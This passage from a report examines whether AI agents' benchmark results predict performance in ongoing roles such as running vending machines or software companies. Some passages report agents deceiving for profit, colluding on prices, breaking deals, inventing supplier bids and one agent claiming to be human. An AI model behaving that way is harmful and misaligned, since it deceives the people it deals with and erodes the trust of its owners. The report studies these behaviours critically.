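Backlund and Petersson also considered whether agents fail because their memory fills up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, which counts against this explanation. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, but with so few data points the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

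In another experiment, the researchers removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, even though the agent had more money. It tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because it lacked the pressure of a regular fee. This is weak evidence, because they ran each version only five times and the results varied widely. But it may still be relevant, since many real roles have no daily reminder that doing nothing has consequences.

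### Higher balances in 2026

Andon Labs has since made the simulation longer and more realistic in Vending-Bench 2. As Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

An undated summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists average balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4. According to the summary, the top models use their tools consistently throughout the year. If so, the best agents of early 2026 had largely overcome the early breakdowns of 2025, and the quality of their decisions was holding them back. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly nine times the Claude Sonnet 4.6 figure, though no person earned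 that amount by playing the game.

Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors but behaved better. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, had used deception to increase their balance. Andon Labs found no such cases with Opus 4.8, although the model still took part in price-fixing.

Two months later, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says it was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each running its own machine, so the figure isn't directly comparable with scores from the single-machine version. The models could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 also made up supplier bids, according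 to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

A higher balance therefore doesn't always mean better management. A real shopkeeper who invents bids may lose suppliers or end up in court, perhaps years later. Nothing that would happen after the simulation's last day affects the score, so an agent can profit by using up goodwill that an ongoing business would need.

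### Twenty machines and a simple rule

An agent can stay on task for months and still run a business badly. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with one shared warehouse and 1,372 products to choose from. Orders take three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan (about $5). Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired product brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

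The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. In a test on later data, their simulation came within 0.7% of the total sales. But they themselves chose the profit margins and how customers react to price, so an agent's earnings in the simulation don't predict what it would earn in reality.

Five agents took part, using models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of them did worse than a program that manages stock by fixed rules. The agents had trouble working out which actions were possible, committed to too much stock or the wrong stock, and often failed to use what they learned to improve their strategy. Improving one measure, such as keeping the machines well stocked, didn't reliably increase profits, because the extra stock and visits also cost money.

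These agents had more feedback than many managers do. Each morning they received a report on their cash, net assets, recent profits, and the stock and sales of every machine. They didn't learn how many customers left because a product was sold out, so they had to estimate the missed demand. The weak results suggest that regular feedback on the overall outcome isn't enough for an agent to work out which of its many decisions to change.

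### A real shop with people watching

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with a real business. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

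The shop lost money. Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 follow-up report that employees had talked the agent into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Vending-Bench's simulated customers can only buy or not buy, so it couldn't have shown how easily real customers could manipulate the agent.

The shop did better in its second phase. The Decoder reports that it became profitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and expanded to New York and London, but the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Anthropic had changed the tools as well as the model. A summary of the follow-up report, *Project Vend*, mentions a customer database, a better view of the stock and a second agent that acted as chief executive. It isn't clear how much each change contributed. As of April 2026, this was the latest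 phase of the shop described in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), a survey of the company's experiments.

Adding a chief executive agent doesn't guarantee that a business run by an agent will succeed. Futurism describes a similar kiosk in a newspaper's office, where one agent ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

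People also supervised the real machines closely. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it had few enough machines to check almost every customer conversation by hand, and that it used other AI agents to look for problems. Anthropic concluded from the second phase that its agents still needed substantial human support. The shop's profit was therefore partly due to the people who built its tools and stepped in when something went wrong.

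## How far do results on finished tasks predict performance in an ongoing role?

Someone deciding whether to put an agent in charge of a shop or a codebase usually knows only how it does on tasks that end. Those results are a reasonable guide to which of two very different models will do better in the role. They don't reliably show whether either will do well enough, because that also depends on complications, background knowledge and supervision that finished tasks mostly leave out.

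### Beyond the messiest tasks

One way to make the prediction is to extend METR's messiness slope, in which the success rate falls 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. METR's rated tasks score no higher than 8, while Kwa and colleagues put a good research paper at 9 to 15. That is 5.8 to 11.8 points above the suite's average of 3.2, so the success rate would fall by 47 to 96 percentage points. An agent that succeeds half the time on average tasks would succeed 3% of the time at a score of 9 and −46% of the time at a score of 15, which is impossible.

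A success rate can't fall below zero, so the line must flatten out somewhere. An alternative is to assume that each point shortens the agent's time horizon by the same factor. Three points shortened it about 3.4-fold in the earlier estimate, so 5.8 points would shorten it about 11-fold and 11.8 points about 130-fold.

| Success rate at a score of 3.2 | Way of extending the slope | At a score of 9 | At a score of 15 |
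|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Straight line | 3% | −46% |
| 50% | Same factor for every point | 11% | 2% |
| 80% | Straight line | 33% | −16% |
| 80% | Same factor for every point | 34% | 6% |

At one doubling every seven months, an 11-fold penalty equals about two years of progress and a 130-fold penalty about four. METR has no data above a score of 8, so it is unclear which method is closer, or whether either is accurate.

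Both methods also assume that a complication does the same harm regardless of which others are present. Some probably overlap. For example, a task that is hard to reset usually also allows permanent mistakes, so having both features may be little worse than having one. Others may make each other worse, since an unnoticed mistake can do more damage when the situation keeps changing.

A single complication can also matter far more than the average one. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a simulated software company for 500 days against a competitor that keeps raising customers' expectations. Removing the competitor made the job much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would presumably have helped a human manager too, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

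### What an insider knows

A long-serving employee knows things that task descriptions leave out. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. METR designed its main tasks to need little of this context. Its experiment with issues from its own repository is the best available evidence of how much context matters.

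The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from only four timed comparisons. A score of 0.25 out of 1 means the work needed changes before merging.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Add weights to a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
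| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the β of 0.86 used earlier, METR's formula predicts an average success rate of about 33% from the contractors' times and 80% from the maintainers' times. The agent's average score was 43%, closer to the prediction from the contractors' times. But the scores include partial credit. The agent also either did very well on an issue or failed it completely, so a different four issues could have given a very different average.

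Witkin argues from the same experiment that METR's horizons are inflated. If a task takes a contractor five hours but someone with the right expertise one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much skilled labour an agent can replace. METR replies, in effect, that a horizon describes a newcomer's work. Witkin's comparison is the relevant one for an ongoing role, because the agent would be replacing someone who knows the job. A 16-hour horizon would then correspond to between one and three hours of an insider's work.

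That conversion may be too harsh for longer jobs. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A fixed delay like this matters less in a job that takes a week.

An agent that stayed in the role might gain the insider's knowledge. If o1 had known as much as the maintainers and performed as predicted from their times, its average on these four issues would have risen from 43% to about 80%. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a difference similar in size to the 11-fold penalty for a messiness score of 9. The gain from insider knowledge could therefore roughly offset the messiness penalty, or either could be larger, and there is too little data to tell which.

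People often need weeks or months to learn a job. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon could acquire context as a new employee does, but they gave this as a reason for choosing the one-month milestone and didn't test it. Current agents depend heavily on their notes. In CEO-Bench, the scaffold clears the agent's history every simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. The agent loses anything it didn't write down unless it can find the information again in the company's records.

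Context also helps people judge the work. Maintainers' scores for the same submissions correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors' scores. The best reviewers of an agent's work are therefore the people whose time it is supposed to save. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a submission, so an agent would save them little time on a five-minute issue even if it were always right.

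### Faults that build up and faults that people repair

Finished tasks also don't show what happens to mistakes afterwards. Suppose an agent introduces e unnoticed faults a week, and people find and repair a fraction d of the existing faults each week. The number of faults then levels off at

e / d

If one new fault appears each week, the total levels off at 2 when people repair half of the faults every week, and at 50 when they repair 2%. Results on finished tasks help to estimate e, the number of new faults per week, but provide no information about d, the share repaired each week, which can matter just as much. A short trial can also mislead, because at the 2% repair rate there would be about 9 faults after ten weeks but 33 after a year.

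Agents working alone seem to repair few of their mistakes. In the maintenance experiments, they rarely fixed faults left by their own earlier work, and Backlund and Petersson found that they rarely recovered once a vending-machine run had gone wrong. But a slow build-up of mistakes can't explain every poor result. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation from 500 days to 50, every model they tested still finished with less money than it started with. A new company may need longer than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers, but these agents did not start well and then fail only because the job was long.

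Colleagues could raise the repair rate considerably by pointing out mistakes, explaining the standard they expect, and taking over duties that the agent does badly. In their reanalysis of METR's time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw at the predicted rate. An agent with a 50% success rate therefore often does some tasks reliably and consistently fails at others. In a role with recurring duties, a manager could learn which ones to delegate, provided someone can tell whether the agent has done them properly. However, asking the agent to try again will often produce the same failure.

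An employer could also give an agent more time than a benchmark allows. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising as agents processed more text, up to 50 million tokens. This suggests most evaluations underestimate what an agent could do without such limits.

More supervision doesn't help much if each correction takes a long time. METR warned in a January note that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the human work, because an agent's remaining failures will probably be more complex. Better models may also remain erratic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, cites a study in which recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving consistently from one run to the next.

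*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) directly tested whether feedback during long work helps. An agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Each crop takes 180 days, and the agent can't change the growing conditions after planting, so it has time for about two rounds. At the end, the agent recommends one set of conditions, and a program calculates the profit from using them in weather the agent hasn't seen.

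After the first planting, each language model's year split into two branches, one where the agent could read measurements from the growing crops and one where it saw only the totals for each finished crop. Average profit was 0.3 to 0.8 euros per square metre lower with the measurements, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.5 euros. The three models planted in two batches, so nothing they read in between could change what they planted. A conventional optimisation program that staggered its planting didn't benefit either, so the measurements may not have been very useful.

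The agents' final recommendations earned 1.3 to 2.7 euros more per square metre than their guesses at the start of the year, though the improvement was statistically clear for only one model. The optimisation program gained 4.3 euros, even though it started from a standard setting used by growers, which was better than the agents' first guesses. All three models were low-cost, and a colleague's explanation of a mistake might be easier to use than a temperature reading. Still, agents don't necessarily benefit from the feedback a role provides.

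### Does task length measure the right thing?

Nguyen and Fithian set out five conditions for a time horizon to be a useful measure of ability. The tasks should represent the real work people care about. A single difficulty for each task and a single ability for each AI system should describe the results well. The time humans take on a task should have a consistent meaning across tasks, and it should predict success. Equal increases in the time horizon should mean equal gains in ability.

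The analysis assumes that the first three conditions hold and tests the other two. METR's software tasks largely meet those two, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier. For an ongoing role, the most important condition is that the tasks represent the work, which refitting the same data cannot test. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship between length and difficulty to continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

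In the same analysis, each system was given a score for its general ability on the tasks, which was not converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which systems are more able, even if the hours on its axis don't correspond to hours of someone's job.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much worse guide to whether AI will succeed at it. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI models did on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people 90 minutes. METR's horizons for GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released that quarter,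 were 9 and 18 minutes. With the same β as before, METR's formula would predict success rates of only 12% and 20% on a 90-minute task.

The horizon can therefore underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and their workers may have graded more leniently than METR's scoring programs. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as evidence that human time only weakly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's note mentions a similar puzzle in freelance software work, where OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success.

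### Rankings carry over better than scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement is almost inevitable. Epoch AI points out that METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. An employer choosing between two models released in the same month can't expect benchmarks to agree as closely.

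An employer also can't tell from a ranking of models whether the best one is good enough. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used eight agent benchmarks to test how well results on some tasks predict results on a whole benchmark. Rankings were predicted more reliably than scores. In one test on web-browsing tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed above 0.90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent.

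How well early results predict later performance also depends on the benchmark. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared models' scores on short coding tests early in development with the finished models' performance as agents. The best test had a rank correlation of 0.830 with later performance, but the tests varied widely in how well they predicted it, and a developer could not have told from the tests themselves which one would be best.

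None of these studies compares finished tasks with ongoing roles, and no study discussed here reports a correlation between the two. The Remote Labor Index of freelance projects and CEO-Bench allow a rough comparison for three models:

| Model | Freelance projects accepted | CEO-Bench: final cash in best of three runs | CEO-Bench: bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
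| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

The order is the same, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six. CEO-Bench also includes five pairs of older and newer models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In all five, the newer model's best run was better than the older model's. General progress therefore seems to carry over to this kind of work.

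The details are less orderly, with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 finishing slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, and an owner who appoints an agent gets only one run. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules made $15.8 million, more than any model, although Chen and colleagues had tuned its settings for their simulation.

Even long simulations can rank the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench but did worse than its predecessors in a vending machine simulation, where Andon Labs found that it had stopped deceiving people for profit. Results also depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in CEO-Bench when they ran in Claude Code and Codex, which are designed for programming, than in the researchers' own minimal scaffold. A company that tests an agent on coding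 tasks and then gives it a different job in the same scaffold could get worse results than it expected because of the scaffold alone.

A role may also need more reliability than any current suite can measure. In a note, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, but its whole suite has 228.

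### A direct test

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging benchmarks by how well their rankings predict rankings on new work, but acknowledges that much of the proposal is untested. A direct test for ongoing roles could use about 30 small software projects, each with a backlog of issues and an owner willing to judge the results. Researchers would first score several agents on finished tasks from those backlogs, using both tests and the owners' reviews. They would publish a prediction of how each agent will do in the role, and then have it look after copies of the projects for six months under four arrangements:

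| Arrangement | Code at the start of each week | Agent keeps its notes | Owner comments on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full role | The agent's own | Yes | Yes |
| Faults repaired | The agent's own, after people have fixed it | Yes | Yes |
| No memory | The agent's own | No | Yes |
| No comments | The agent's own | Yes | No |

Comparing the full role with each of the other arrangements would show the effect of lasting faults, accumulated context or feedback. At the end, reviewers who don't know which arrangement produced which code would count the remaining faults and judge whether they would keep the agent in the role. The researchers would also record the hours people spent supervising and repairing its work. Human developers new to the projects should do the full role too, since people might also struggle with it.

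Ding and Feng's study is a good example of how to handle the statistics. They fixed their analysis in advance, used a pilot to decide how many sites they needed, and chose 2 euros per square metre as the smallest difference that would matter. They averaged repeated runs at the same site before comparing methods, because those runs aren't independent. CEO-Bench, by contrast, ran each model three times with the same random seed, so its results may partly reflect one simulated market.

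If the study compared only rankings, it would need many models. With eight models, a rank correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. With 30 models, the interval would still run from about 0.45 to 0.85, and including older models to reach that number would bring back the problem of release dates. Predicting each agent's result on each project and measuring the error would be more informative.

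Simulated roles would be cheaper, but results from them might not carry over to real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment on customer-service tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

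Records from real businesses may be a useful compromise. The company that Backlund and Petersson founded has deployed agents in real cafes, stores and radio stations, and Petersson has described how to turn their operating histories into repeatable evaluations. But these histories record only what followed from the decisions actually made. If a new agent sets a different price or orders from a different supplier, the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened, and the longer the test continues, the more its result depends on those estimates.
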